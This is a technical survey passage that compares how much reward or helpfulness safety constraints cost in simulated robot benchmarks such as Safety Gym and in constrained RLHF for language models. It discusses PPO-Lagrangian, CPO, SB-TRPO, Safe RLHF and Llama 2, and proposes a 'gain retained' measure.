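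*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also covers ordinary RLHF, which can reduce performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It cites a comparison of remedies in which merging models worked best, and concludes that such methods reduce the loss but leave a slight one.

The large reasoning losses in *Safety Tax* don't necessarily carry over to constrained RLHF, whose KL penalty discourages the model from changing so much. Measuring the cost limit's effect on reasoning would require testing models trained with and without it, using the same data and KL penalty.

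## The cost of constraints in simulated robot benchmarks

The performance lost to safety constraints is easier to measure for simulated robots than for language models. The simulator counts every unsafe contact, so the measurement doesn't depend on a learned cost model or an AI judge. In the first large benchmark, researchers also trained the same robots without a cost limit, an unconstrained baseline that most language-model papers lack. Robots that had to meet the limit lost most of their reward, but part of that loss came from robots that never learned the task.

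### Return lost in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses, as part of their 2019 argument for separate cost limits. It has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car must coordinate two driven wheels. Doggo has four legs and must learn to walk before it can do the tasks. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing whichever button is highlighted, and pushing a box to a goal.

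The robots must avoid things that include danger zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Each combination of robot and task has an easier and a harder version with obstacles, for 18 environments in total. The software rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, so a robot can't memorise a route.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode, which allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps on average. They ran every algorithm with three random seeds, for 10 million steps on the Point and Car robots and 100 million on Doggo.

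They tested PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier on cost and was later used in Safe RLHF. They also tested TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), an older algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier. A fifth algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO, 2017), calculates a new penalty at every update, which is meant to keep each successive policy within the limit.

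The table gives averages over the 18 environments. Return is the total reward in an episode, as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's. Excess cost is the cost above 25, as a fraction of PPO's excess.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (no limit) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO (no limit) | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

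PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the cost limit, but its return was 76% lower than PPO's. CPO's return was only 22% lower, but it removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO's updates. The result surprised them because CPO's developers had found the opposite ranking, though probably in easier environments.

CPO is a constrained form of TRPO, so it provides a rough middle point on the curve between TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. From TRPO to CPO, return falls by 0.58 for each unit of excess cost removed, and from CPO to TRPO-Lagrangian, it falls by 0.79. The return lost per unit therefore seems to rise as the robots get safer, although the three algorithms can differ in how well they train as well as in how strictly they enforce the limit.

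Dividing every return by PPO's also makes TRPO-Lagrangian look better than it should. With the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.57 of PPO's return, compared with 0.35 for PPO-Lagrangian, but plain TRPO earned 1.44 times PPO's return. TRPO-Lagrangian kept about 39% of plain TRPO's return, which is close to PPO-Lagrangian's 35%, so most of its apparent advantage came from a better underlying algorithm.

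### How failed training inflates the loss

The averages hide large differences between environments.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return |
|---|---|---|
| Nine easier versions | 0.354 | 0.509 |
| Nine harder versions | 0.126 | 0.153 |
| Point robot | 0.348 | 0.565 |
| Car robot | 0.373 | 0.374 |
| Doggo robot | 0.000 | 0.054 |

Acting safely does account for some of the drop from easier to harder versions. The harder versions have more obstacles, so a robot that avoids them has to take longer detours, while one that ignores them can often drive straight through.

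Doggo's result is harder to interpret this way. The constrained algorithms taught the simpler robots to avoid hazards but failed with Doggo, even though unconstrained PPO taught it to walk and earn high returns. Excluding Doggo raises PPO-Lagrangian's average return from 0.24 to 0.36.

A likely reason is that the penalty arrives too early. A robot still learning to move stumbles into hazards before it can earn much reward. The multiplier rises, and the quickest way to lower the cost is to stop moving. Standing still, the robot rarely touches anything, but it also gets no experience of reaching goals. This explanation would fit Ray and colleagues' warning about penalties that are too large, but they didn't test whether it accounts for Doggo's result.

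A simple calculation suggests that Doggo can earn more than zero return within the cost limit. In the easier version of the goal task, the average costs in the published learning curves stay below about 140. Suppose a controller ran the unconstrained policy in 17 of every 100 episodes and kept the robot still in the rest. If a stationary robot touches nothing, the average cost would be below 24, which meets the limit, and the return would be 17% of PPO's. This controller would be a bad choice because it is unsafe in a sixth of its episodes and meets the limit only on average. But a policy that walked around the hazards should do better still. PPO-Lagrangian's return of zero is therefore due more to a failure of training than to the limit.

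The 76% loss could be an overestimate for other robots as well, because the best possible constrained policy would have at least as high a return as the one PPO-Lagrangian found. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and caution that better results are possible with each type of algorithm. However, better tuning could also raise the return of unconstrained PPO, which would make the loss larger.

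Later researchers adopted the same way of scoring. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), for example, divides its scores by the results of unconstrained PPO in a six-environment version of the benchmark. Its summary figure then rescales each measure so that the best algorithm gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The figure therefore shows how the algorithms rank, but not how much return any of them lost.

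### The loss depends on where the limit is

Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 everywhere. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured how return changes across a range of costs. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, which the Peking group behind Safe RLHF developed as the successor to Safety Gym. In the four navigation tasks, a Point robot must avoid obstacles or stay inside a boundary. In the four velocity tasks, a simulated walking or running body must move forward as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit.

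For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per multiplier. They also trained robots at two cost limits per task, with a well-chosen fixed multiplier and with two methods that adjust the multiplier automatically. The experiments took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

The next table gives the results for the ordinary adaptive method, which raises the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost. The final costs are in brackets.

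| Task | Stricter limit | Return (cost) | Looser limit | Return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 6.6 (9.1) | 25 | 22.8 (25.5) |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.5 (7.8) | 25 | 5.6 (26.7) |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.6 (8.9) | 25 | 4.4 (25.4) |
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 42.4 (9.6) | 25 | 41.8 (19.9) |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,683 (24.5) | 400 | 1,683 (358) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3,128 (22.6) | 400 | 3,400 (382) |
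| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,746 (22.3) | 400 | 2,940 (315) |
| Ant | 25 | 3,387 (27.8) | 400 | 2,727 (323) |

In PointGoal1, where the robot drives to a series of goals, tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 lowered return by 71%. With the limit set at 25, the robot slightly exceeded it. In PointCircle1, where the robot earns reward by circling inside a boundary, the same change had almost no effect on return. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks could therefore misjudge how much a tighter limit reduces return in the other.

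Ant's return was lower under the looser limit, although loosening a limit can't lower the best achievable return. The ten runs at the looser limit had a standard deviation of 1,055, compared with 23 at the stricter one, so the drop is probably due to unstable training.

Spoor and colleagues plotted return against cost for all the fixed multipliers and picked out three shapes:

- In PointCircle1, the curve is steep at costs below about 20 and nearly flat above that.
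- In PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant, so each further reduction in cost lowers return by about the same amount.
- In Hopper, the curve is steep below about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

A single limit gives only one point on such a curve, and the limit of 25 falls on a different part of the curve in each task. The ranking of two algorithms can also reverse when the limit changes. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three limits that cover both steep and flat parts of the curve. They suggest limits of 20 and 150 for PointCircle1, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper.

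The curves' exact shapes are less certain than the general point, because Spoor and colleagues smoothed them and individual runs in PointCircle1 don't fit the published description well. Robots with average costs between about 4 and 10 still earned returns of 41 to 45, so the steep part of the true curve probably begins well below a cost of 20.

Imperfect training may also partly explain Hopper's second steep stretch. A controller that chose at random between two policies at the start of each episode would have an average return and cost on the straight line between theirs. The best achievable curve therefore cannot dip below such a line, but a curve that flattens and then steepens does, so either training failed to find better policies or the smoothing distorted the curve.

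These experiments measure how much return is lost for each additional gain in safety, but not the total return lost. Spoor and colleagues don't report a run with a multiplier of zero, so there is no unconstrained return to compare with. The run with their lowest multiplier, 0.1, is fairly close to unconstrained.

### Adjusting the multiplier more quickly

The swings in cost that theory predicts for adaptive multipliers also occur with simulated robots. In the ordinary update, the multiplier depends on a running sum of past excesses over the cost limit. Engineers call this integral control, and it tends to overshoot when used alone.

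Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed the standard engineering remedy, known as PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. Their multiplier is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the current excess cost, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost has fallen. The three $K$ values are settings that the researcher chooses. If cost is 20 above the limit and $K_I = 0.01$, the integral term adds only 0.2 at each update. A proportional term with $K_P = 0.25$ adds 5 immediately and disappears as soon as cost returns to the limit. The derivative term responds to rising cost even before the robot breaks the limit.

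Raising $K_I$ alone can also stop the swings, but Stooke and colleagues found that high values lowered return. The multiplier jumped between extremes, so at many updates the robot learned almost entirely from cost. With a proportional term and a moderate $K_I$, the multiplier stayed steadier and the robot could keep learning from reward. In a harder Doggo task with a limit of 50, this combination reached high returns with far fewer violations than the ordinary method. Constrained robots had therefore been losing some return because of how the multiplier moved.

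It isn't clear how much this lowers the losses that Ray and colleagues measured. Stooke and colleagues plotted final return against total excess cost during training, so a robot could do better on the plot by breaking the limit less often early on. Their Doggo robots did learn to walk and earn reward, but with limits of 50 to 200 instead of 25, and with a neural network that had memory, which the original robots lacked.

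PID control didn't consistently beat the ordinary update in tests by Spoor and colleagues. In PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, PID control ended with a return of 22.3 and a cost of 27.5. It missed its limit and produced almost the same result as the ordinary update with a limit of 25. But Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID configuration, with $K_P$ set to 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used $K_P$ values of 0.25 and 1 in their main tests, so the later tests provide little evidence about what a strong proportional term can do.

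### Requiring zero cost

A limit of 25 makes sense if cost stands for wear and tear, but not if each unit is a collision with a person. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that the limit should be zero in such cases. A zero limit is difficult for Lagrangian methods because cost in these environments is never negative, so the average can't fall below the limit and the multiplier can only rise. If the multiplier starts too low, the robot may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it grows too high, it can't come back down.

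When CPO can't find a policy near the current one that meets the cost limit, it ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost most. This happens often when the limit is zero, and the robot can settle into behaviour that is safe but useless.

SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) requires a smaller cost reduction at each update than CPO does. It calculates the best step for reward and the best step for lowering cost, then mixes them. The mixture must achieve a fixed share of the largest predicted cost reduction, which Wagner and colleagues set at 75%. Suppose the cost step would lower cost by 4 and the reward step would raise it by 1. The mixture must lower cost by at least 3, so the cost step gets 80% of the weight and the reward step gets 20%. If the reward step lowered cost by 3, the algorithm would use that step alone. A required share of 100% would reproduce CPO's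 behaviour.

In theory, repeated updates of this kind lead to zero cost and the highest return possible at that cost, if the environment has finitely many states and actions and each update is exact. Wagner and colleagues compared a practical version with ten existing algorithms on the hardest Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and two velocity tasks, using five seeds. The table gives some of the results. CUP, in the last row, first takes a step towards higher reward and then adjusts the policy to meet the limit.

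| Algorithm, with a limit of zero | PointGoal2: return | PointGoal2: cost | CarCircle2: return | CarCircle2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 8.7 | 22 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 9.6 | 48 |

In PointGoal2, SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had nearly the same cost, but SB-TRPO earned a much higher return. TRPO-Lagrangian's result alone would have suggested that safety at that level requires giving up far more return than it does. In CarCircle2, SB-TRPO had both a higher return and a lower cost than CPO.

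Even so, SB-TRPO didn't meet the zero-cost limit in the harder tasks. About a third of its PointGoal2 episodes included at least one unsafe contact, and no algorithm came close to perfect safety there. Wagner and colleagues think the cost signal is part of the problem, because a robot gets a cost only when it touches a hazard and so learns nothing from a near miss. They recommend adding separate safeguards before using such a robot.

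This comparison again lacks an unconstrained robot, but CUP's result allows a rough estimate of the lost return. The best unconstrained return in PointGoal2 should be at least 7.2, since CUP reached that. SB-TRPO's return of 2.4 would then be at least two-thirds lower, and the return of a robot with no unsafe contact at all might be lower still.

Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the older algorithms a looser limit of 15 instead of zero. They conclude that in the easier tasks this made the robots less safe without substantially raising their return. That is true of TRPO-Lagrangian in CarCircle2, but not of CPO. Their measure of return there counts only episodes without any unsafe contact, and CPO's score rose from 1.0 to 8.3 even though its share of such episodes fell from 99% to 54%. The zero limit had apparently kept CPO from learning the task.

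### A racing task where the limit had little effect

A flat curve can also mean that training never enforced the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, found an example in FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car drives around a track with barricades and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it is touching one.

Plain PPO barely learned this task. Its return was 1.3 and its cost was 269, compared with 0.7 and 56 for PPO-Lagrangian. The 46% drop in return means little because neither car made much progress.

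Tetteh and Fleming added a bonus based on camera images to help the car learn. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text, to compare each frame with descriptions of safe and efficient driving. They then trained PPO-Lagrangian with this bonus at three cost limits.

| Cost limit | Return | Cost | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 | 11.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 | 15.7 |
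| 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 |

Tightening the limit from 35 to 15 more than doubled the amount by which cost exceeded it, mainly because the limit fell while cost hardly changed. The results at 15 and 35 come from one run each, and the differences in cost are no larger than the variation between seeds at a limit of 25. A plot of return against the *limit* would be flat, but it would not show that safety leaves return unchanged, because none of the cars met the limit.

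The returns are also a poor measure of driving. The bonus at each step is 0.1 times a matching score between 0 and 1. An image with no similarity to the descriptions still scores 0.5, which adds 50 points over 1,000 steps. If the reported returns include the bonus, as their size suggests, a car that never moves could receive most of the 63.8 points.

Tetteh and Fleming's full method also raises the multiplier when the images look dangerous, and gives less weight to images with ambiguous CLIP scores. Over five seeds, the average cost fell to 22.5, below the limit of 25, and four of the five cars met the limit. Return fell to 31.8. But this weighting also shrinks the bonus, so the lower return doesn't necessarily mean the cars drove worse.

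## Comparing the language-model curves with the robot benchmarks

Safe RLHF made Alpaca-7B safer and more helpful. It uses the PPO-Lagrangian algorithm, but robots trained with the same algorithm lost 76% of their reward.

Much of the contrast comes from the choice of baseline. Dai and colleagues compared their models with the reference model, Alpaca-7B, while Ray and colleagues compared their robots with the unconstrained optimum. The same model can do better than the first baseline and still fall short of the second.

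The two findings are therefore compatible, but that doesn't mean safety requires the same sacrifice in both fields. We would need a measure that works for both to check this.

### Why a percentage loss doesn't carry over

Dividing a robot's return by the return of unconstrained PPO makes sense in Safety Gym because return has a natural zero. A robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, so one that makes no progress has a return of about zero.

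A reward model trained on comparisons has no such zero. In the three-response example, a weight of 0.7 on cost lowers the reward by 47%, but adding 10 to every score would make the same drop only 7%. So a figure like "76% of reward lost" has no direct counterpart for a language model.

### The gain retained

A better measure for language models is the share of the available improvement that survives the constraint:

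$$\text{gain retained} = \frac{R_{\text{constrained}} - R_{\text{reference}}}{R_{\text{unconstrained}} - R_{\text{reference}}}$$

At 100%, the constraint does not reduce helpfulness. At 0%, the trained model is only as helpful as the reference model, and below 0% it is less helpful.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either difference, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change the ratio. The constant can even differ between prompts, as long as all three models answer the same prompts. Reward models can contain such shifts because they are trained on human comparisons made only between answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues give the same reason for stating their safety constraint as an improvement over the reference model.

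In the three-response example, the policy that just meets a cost limit of zero keeps 50% of the gain, compared with 21% at a weight of 0.7 and −7% at a weight of 1.

Win rates need to be converted to reward gains before they are divided, because they flatten as they approach 100%. If every model's opponent is the reference model, a win rate of $w$ corresponds to a reward gain of roughly $\ln(w/(1-w))$. If a helpfulness-only model won 90% of its comparisons and a constrained model won 80%, the constrained model would retain 1.39/2.20, or 63%, of the gain. Elo gains are already on this scale and can be divided directly.

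Few studies report all three numbers. Huang and colleagues tested all three kinds of model but plotted only the helpfulness results. Dai and colleagues also plotted only the helpfulness results for their model with a weight of 0.01, the closest they have to an unconstrained optimum. Liu and colleagues give the rewards for Constrained DPO. Kim and colleagues use a helpfulness scale on which the starting model scores 0 and the helpfulness-only model scores 10, so a score of 7 means that a model retained 70% of the gain.

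| Model | Tested by | Gain retained | Safety reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | Liu and colleagues | 57% | Average cost of −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | Liu and colleagues | 26% | Average cost of −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF | Kim and colleagues | 42% | 89% of answers safe |
| SafeDPO | Kim and colleagues | 46% | 97% safe |
| MoCAN, λ from 0.1 to 2 | Kim and colleagues | 60–65% | 41–50% safe |
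| PeCAN, λ = 0.15 | Kim and colleagues | 54% | 48% safe |
| PeCAN, λ = 1 | Kim and colleagues | 9% | 88% safe |

The models that became much safer kept between 9% and 57% of the available helpfulness gain. MoCAN kept more, but 45% of the starting model's answers were already safe, so it gave up helpfulness for very little added safety. The share of the gain a model kept therefore means little without its level of safety.

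Problems with the underlying scores also affect these percentages. Safe RLHF's gain retained is 42% with the unified scorers but about 210% with the Beaver-v1 scorers. It is negative with Kim and colleagues' human raters, who ignored safety when judging helpfulness, because they rated fewer of Safe RLHF's answers as helpful than of the starting model's.

Judging by human ratings, Beaver-v3 probably kept more than 24% of the helpfulness gain that an unconstrained model would have achieved. Human judges gave it a gain of 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B. If that were only 24% of the unconstrained gain, the unconstrained model would have gained about 1,500 points, which means beating Alpaca-7B on 99.98% of prompts. A win rate that high is hard to believe, because annotators agreed about helpfulness only 69% of the time.

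### What serves as the reference for a robot

An untrained robot can serve as the reference model that Safety Gym lacks. Ray and colleagues don't give its return, but it is probably close to zero, since random movements should take a robot away from the goal about as often as towards it. The gain retained is then a constrained method's return divided by that of its unconstrained version, which is 24% for PPO-Lagrangian and about 30% for TRPO-Lagrangian.

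Small errors in this assumption don't matter much. PPO-Lagrangian would retain 20% of the gain if an untrained robot earned 5% of PPO's return, and 28% if the robot earned −5%.

Constrained DPO with a weight of 0.4 is the closest match among the language models. It met its cost limit, which PPO-Lagrangian nearly did too, and it kept 57% of its gain. On the common measure, the language model lost less, but both losses are large. This contrast is much weaker than the one between a 76% loss and a gain on both axes.

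Even this comparison is loose, because the robot's gain is everything it has learned, while the language model's gain is only what the last stage of training added to a model that could already answer questions. Suppose an untrained network, which produces random text, would score −20 on Kim and colleagues' scale (an invented figure). Measured from there, Safe RLHF would retain 81% of the gain instead of 42%. Using the same kind of reference point for both fields would therefore widen the gap between their results again.

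### Other differences between the two settings

Several other differences affect how large the loss looks.

| Difference | Robots | Language models | Effect on the measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an episode | 1,000 steps | One response | Larger for robots, because detours take time and it is harder to learn which movement led to a contact |
| Starting point | Random policy | Competent model | Larger for robots, because some never learn the task |
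| KL penalty towards a reference | None | Yes | Either direction, depending on the limit |
| Source of the cost | Programmed count of contacts | Learned score | Smaller for language models if training exploits errors in the score |
| Test cases | Hazards in every environment | Often a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts | Smaller for language models, because harmless prompts dilute the average |
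| Safe fallback | Stopping, which earns nothing | Refusing, which some judges reward | Smaller for language models |
| Cost during training | Counted | Rarely reported | Larger for robots, because the limit applies while they are still learning |

Most of these differences make safety appear to reduce performance more in the robot benchmarks than in the language-model results. None of the studies isolates the effect of each difference, but simple calculations give an idea of how they work.

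The KL penalty keeps the constrained and unconstrained policies close to the same reference model. Whether this reduces the loss depends on whether the reference model already meets the limit, as the three-response example shows. The reference model's average cost in that example is −0.33, so it meets a limit of 0 but not a limit of −1.

| KL penalty | Gain retained, limit of 0 | Gain retained, limit of −1 |
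|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| β = 1 | 50% | −9% |
| β = 3 | 67% | −73% |

With a limit of 0, a strong penalty keeps the unconstrained policy close to the reference model, so there is less change for the constraint to reverse. The constrained policy must move away from the reference model to become safer when the limit is −1. The penalty then leaves it little room to become more helpful as well, and the available gain is smaller.

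Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts, and its average cost-model score was well above zero in Peng and colleagues' tests. It is therefore closer to the second case, where the KL penalty makes the loss of helpfulness from safety look larger. The effect is probably modest, because the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 is small compared with score differences of several points.

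Safety Gym also includes nine environments without hazards, which researchers use to check that a robot can learn the task at all. Ray and colleagues left these out of their averages. A cost limit has no effect where there are no hazards, so PPO-Lagrangian should match PPO there. Including the nine would raise PPO-Lagrangian's average return from 24% to about 49% of PPO's, without any change in the robots' behaviour.

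Harmless prompts similarly raise a chatbot's average gain retained. This dilution probably explains little of Dai and colleagues' result, because their evaluation prompts lean heavily towards risky topics. It matters more for tests that use ordinary requests.

A language model can refuse any prompt, and a refusal usually gets a low score from the cost model. A robot's nearest equivalent is to stay where it is, but then it earns almost no reward for the rest of the episode, and moving objects in some environments could still hit it. A refusal affects only one prompt, and GPT-4 may even rate it as more helpful than a harmful answer that does what the user asked.

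Tests made up of harmful prompts also don't measure how much helpfulness a model loses by refusing harmless requests. Safety Gym, by contrast, measures return and safety in the same test, so a robot that stops too often gets a lower return.

**Harm during training.** Ray and colleagues also report the cost rate, the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They chose it because an unsafe action in the real world does damage whenever it happens. PPO-Lagrangian ended training with 3% of PPO's excess cost, but its cost rate was 25% of PPO's, and CPO's was 65% of PPO's. When two algorithms both meet the limit, Ray and colleagues prefer one only if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and better on at least one.

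The cost rate has acknowledged weaknesses. A run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one, and a dangerous start can have little effect on the rate of a long run.

The Safe RLHF paper's closest equivalent to a measure of safety throughout training is a plot of the moving average of cost during the first round. Language-model developers have less reason to track safety during training, since training outputs seldom reach the public. They can therefore leave safety to a second training step, as Wachi and colleagues' method allows, and this can help the final model. A robot might also benefit from learning to walk before it is penalized for touching things. But a real robot trained this way would cause damage while learning, which Ray and colleagues wanted to prevent.

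### What the curves have in common

In both fields, results depend heavily on the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues chose a fixed multiplier for each robot task and cost limit, then trained ten robots with it. For the four-legged Ant with a limit of 25, the return averaged −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697. The ordinary adaptive method averaged 3,387, with a standard deviation of 23. In the Safe RLHF experiment, Dai and colleagues judged a weight of 0.5 too low and 5 too high, so the useful range spanned less than a factor of ten.

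A multiplier that works well in one study isn't a good guide to what will work in another. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient so that reward and cost influence the policy equally when $\lambda = 1$. Dai and colleagues didn't, so the balance in their experiment depends on the scales of the two learned scores. Both teams divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, but this doesn't make a multiplier of 2 equivalent in the two studies.

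In both fields, the performance lost for each gain in safety also grows as the system gets safer. In PointGoal1, Spoor and colleagues' fixed multipliers gave a return of 5.8 at a cost of 8.5 and a return of 23.8 at a cost of 25.5, or about 1.06 more return per unit of cost. Their PID-controlled robots reached 24.7 at a cost of 30.8, which added only about 0.17 per unit. A designer could tighten the cost limit from 31 to 25 and lose very little return, but would lose most of it by tightening the limit further to 8. On MoCAN's estimated curve, the helpfulness lost per point of safety likewise nearly triples between the lower and upper halves.

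Single-point comparisons are unreliable for both robots and chatbots. Constrained DPO retains 57% of its gain at one weight and 26% at another, and neither figure describes the method as a whole. A more informative plot would show the gain retained against the share of excess cost removed. Neither axis would have units, so results from both fields could appear on the same plot. Ray and colleagues already report the data needed to do this for robots. For language models, researchers would need to train an unconstrained model and several constrained models with different limits, all with the same optimiser and $\beta$.

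### One algorithm in several settings

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) come close to testing one constrained algorithm in both fields. They ran it in a simple grid world, on an autonomous driving benchmark and on a mathematical reasoning task. In the grid world, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 board to reach a goal. It has to avoid lava, which covers a fifth of the tiles, and recharge before its battery falls below 10%. Both rules have a limit of 1%.

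Their algorithm extends GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method for training language models. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't require training a separate network to predict rewards.

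A developer who trains with both a reward and a cost can standardise them before or after combining them. Girgis and colleagues show that combining first creates a problem for adaptive multipliers, because the standard deviation of the combined score depends on the multipliers, and changing one therefore changes the size of every other term in the update. They instead standardise the reward and cost separately, then add them with the multipliers as weights. They report that this version kept to its limits better in all three settings and performed the task as well or better.

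Their solution makes it harder to read the price of safety from the multiplier, because the exchange rate between reward and cost varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 1, and the cost is 1 when a response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. If half the responses break the rule, the cost has a standard deviation of 0.5, so equal weights on the standardised scores amount to 2 units of reward per unit of cost. If one response in ten breaks it, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the rate is 3.3. The trained policy therefore need not lie on the ideal curve for any single $\lambda$. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

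In the grid world, Girgis and colleagues compare two ways of enforcing the same limits, which doesn't measure how much the limits themselves reduce performance. The mathematics problem is a language-model task, but it doesn't involve a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Another approach would be to give robots some of the advantages language models have. Ray and colleagues suggested training a robot in one environment, then moving it to a version of the same task with different safety requirements. A researcher could start with a Doggo that has learned to walk in an environment without hazards, then add the hazards, the cost limit and a KL penalty towards the walking policy. If the robot kept most of its return, much of the original loss would have come from learning to walk and to be safe at the same time.

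## Evidence from large production models and agents

Most of the models on the published curves have about 7 billion parameters and answer one question at a time. AI companies have tested both helpfulness and harmlessness in larger models, but they trained most of those models with methods other than constrained RLHF. Their results can still show whether the trade-off persists at larger sizes and whether a different training objective avoids some of it.

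### Anthropic's helpful and harmless models

Bai and colleagues (2022) used ordinary RLHF with no cost limit. They trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the mix of the two datasets determined how much weight safety received.

The helpfulness-only models, which serve as the unconstrained baseline, were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Models trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data were much less harmful and still very helpful, although the crowdworkers' Elo ratings showed a tension between the two goals. In conversations where nobody was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, crowdworkers preferred the best of these models to professional writers about 57% of the time.

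In the harmlessness conversations, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but thought it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A model trained on such data may learn what to avoid without learning what a safe and useful answer looks like.

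Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted less as reward models grew, and the proportions of the two datasets mattered less. Bai and colleagues also warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The 7-billion-parameter curves may therefore overstate how much helpfulness a larger model would lose. But the size comparison mostly concerns the accuracy of reward models, so it doesn't show how much smaller that loss would be.

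Larger reward models were also harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one and scored them with both. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Circular scoring, which affects several of the curves from smaller models, should therefore distort results less at scale, but some distortion remains.

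For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so a model with twice the divergence had gained about 41% more reward. If a helpfulness-only model trained for longer than a safer one, part of the gap between them would be due to the extra training rather than safety.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic study, starts with models already trained for helpfulness and uses feedback from an AI system to make them harmless. This isn't constrained RLHF either, but it is useful for measuring the price of safety because the reference model is already close to the unconstrained optimum, so the two baselines nearly coincide.

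### Meta's separate reward models and judges

Meta trained Llama 2 (2023), whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Under a fixed rule, training used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or if the response's safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold, the safety model flagged only 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

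This rule has no cost limit or multiplier. On ordinary prompts, a response gains nothing from being safer once it clears the threshold. On risky prompts, only safety affects the score, so a refusal can score higher than a safe, helpful answer.

Meta's researchers also measured something close to a helpfulness–safety frontier. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and raised the amount of safety data in steps from none to about 100,000 samples. The average safety score rose while the average helpfulness score stayed level. They thought helpfulness held steady because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data. More safety data led to more refusals of harmless requests, but the rate on ordinary helpfulness prompts was only about 0.05%. Meta's own reward models produced the helpfulness scores, and the loss of helpfulness could be larger on borderline questions, where false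 refusals were much more common.

Constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, is closer to Safe RLHF. Its judges, some simple rules and some language models, check each response for violations such as unsafe content, factual errors and unjustified refusals. Training favours responses that score well and pass the checks. CGPO constrains harm and over-refusal separately and doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier.

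CGPO beat PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, and by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Part of its advantage came from preventing the policy from exploiting the reward model, which was a severe problem with PPO on coding tasks. Constraints can therefore raise performance when they correct a faulty reward. These gains don't show how much helpfulness the safety judge alone would remove.

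### OpenAI's safe-completion training

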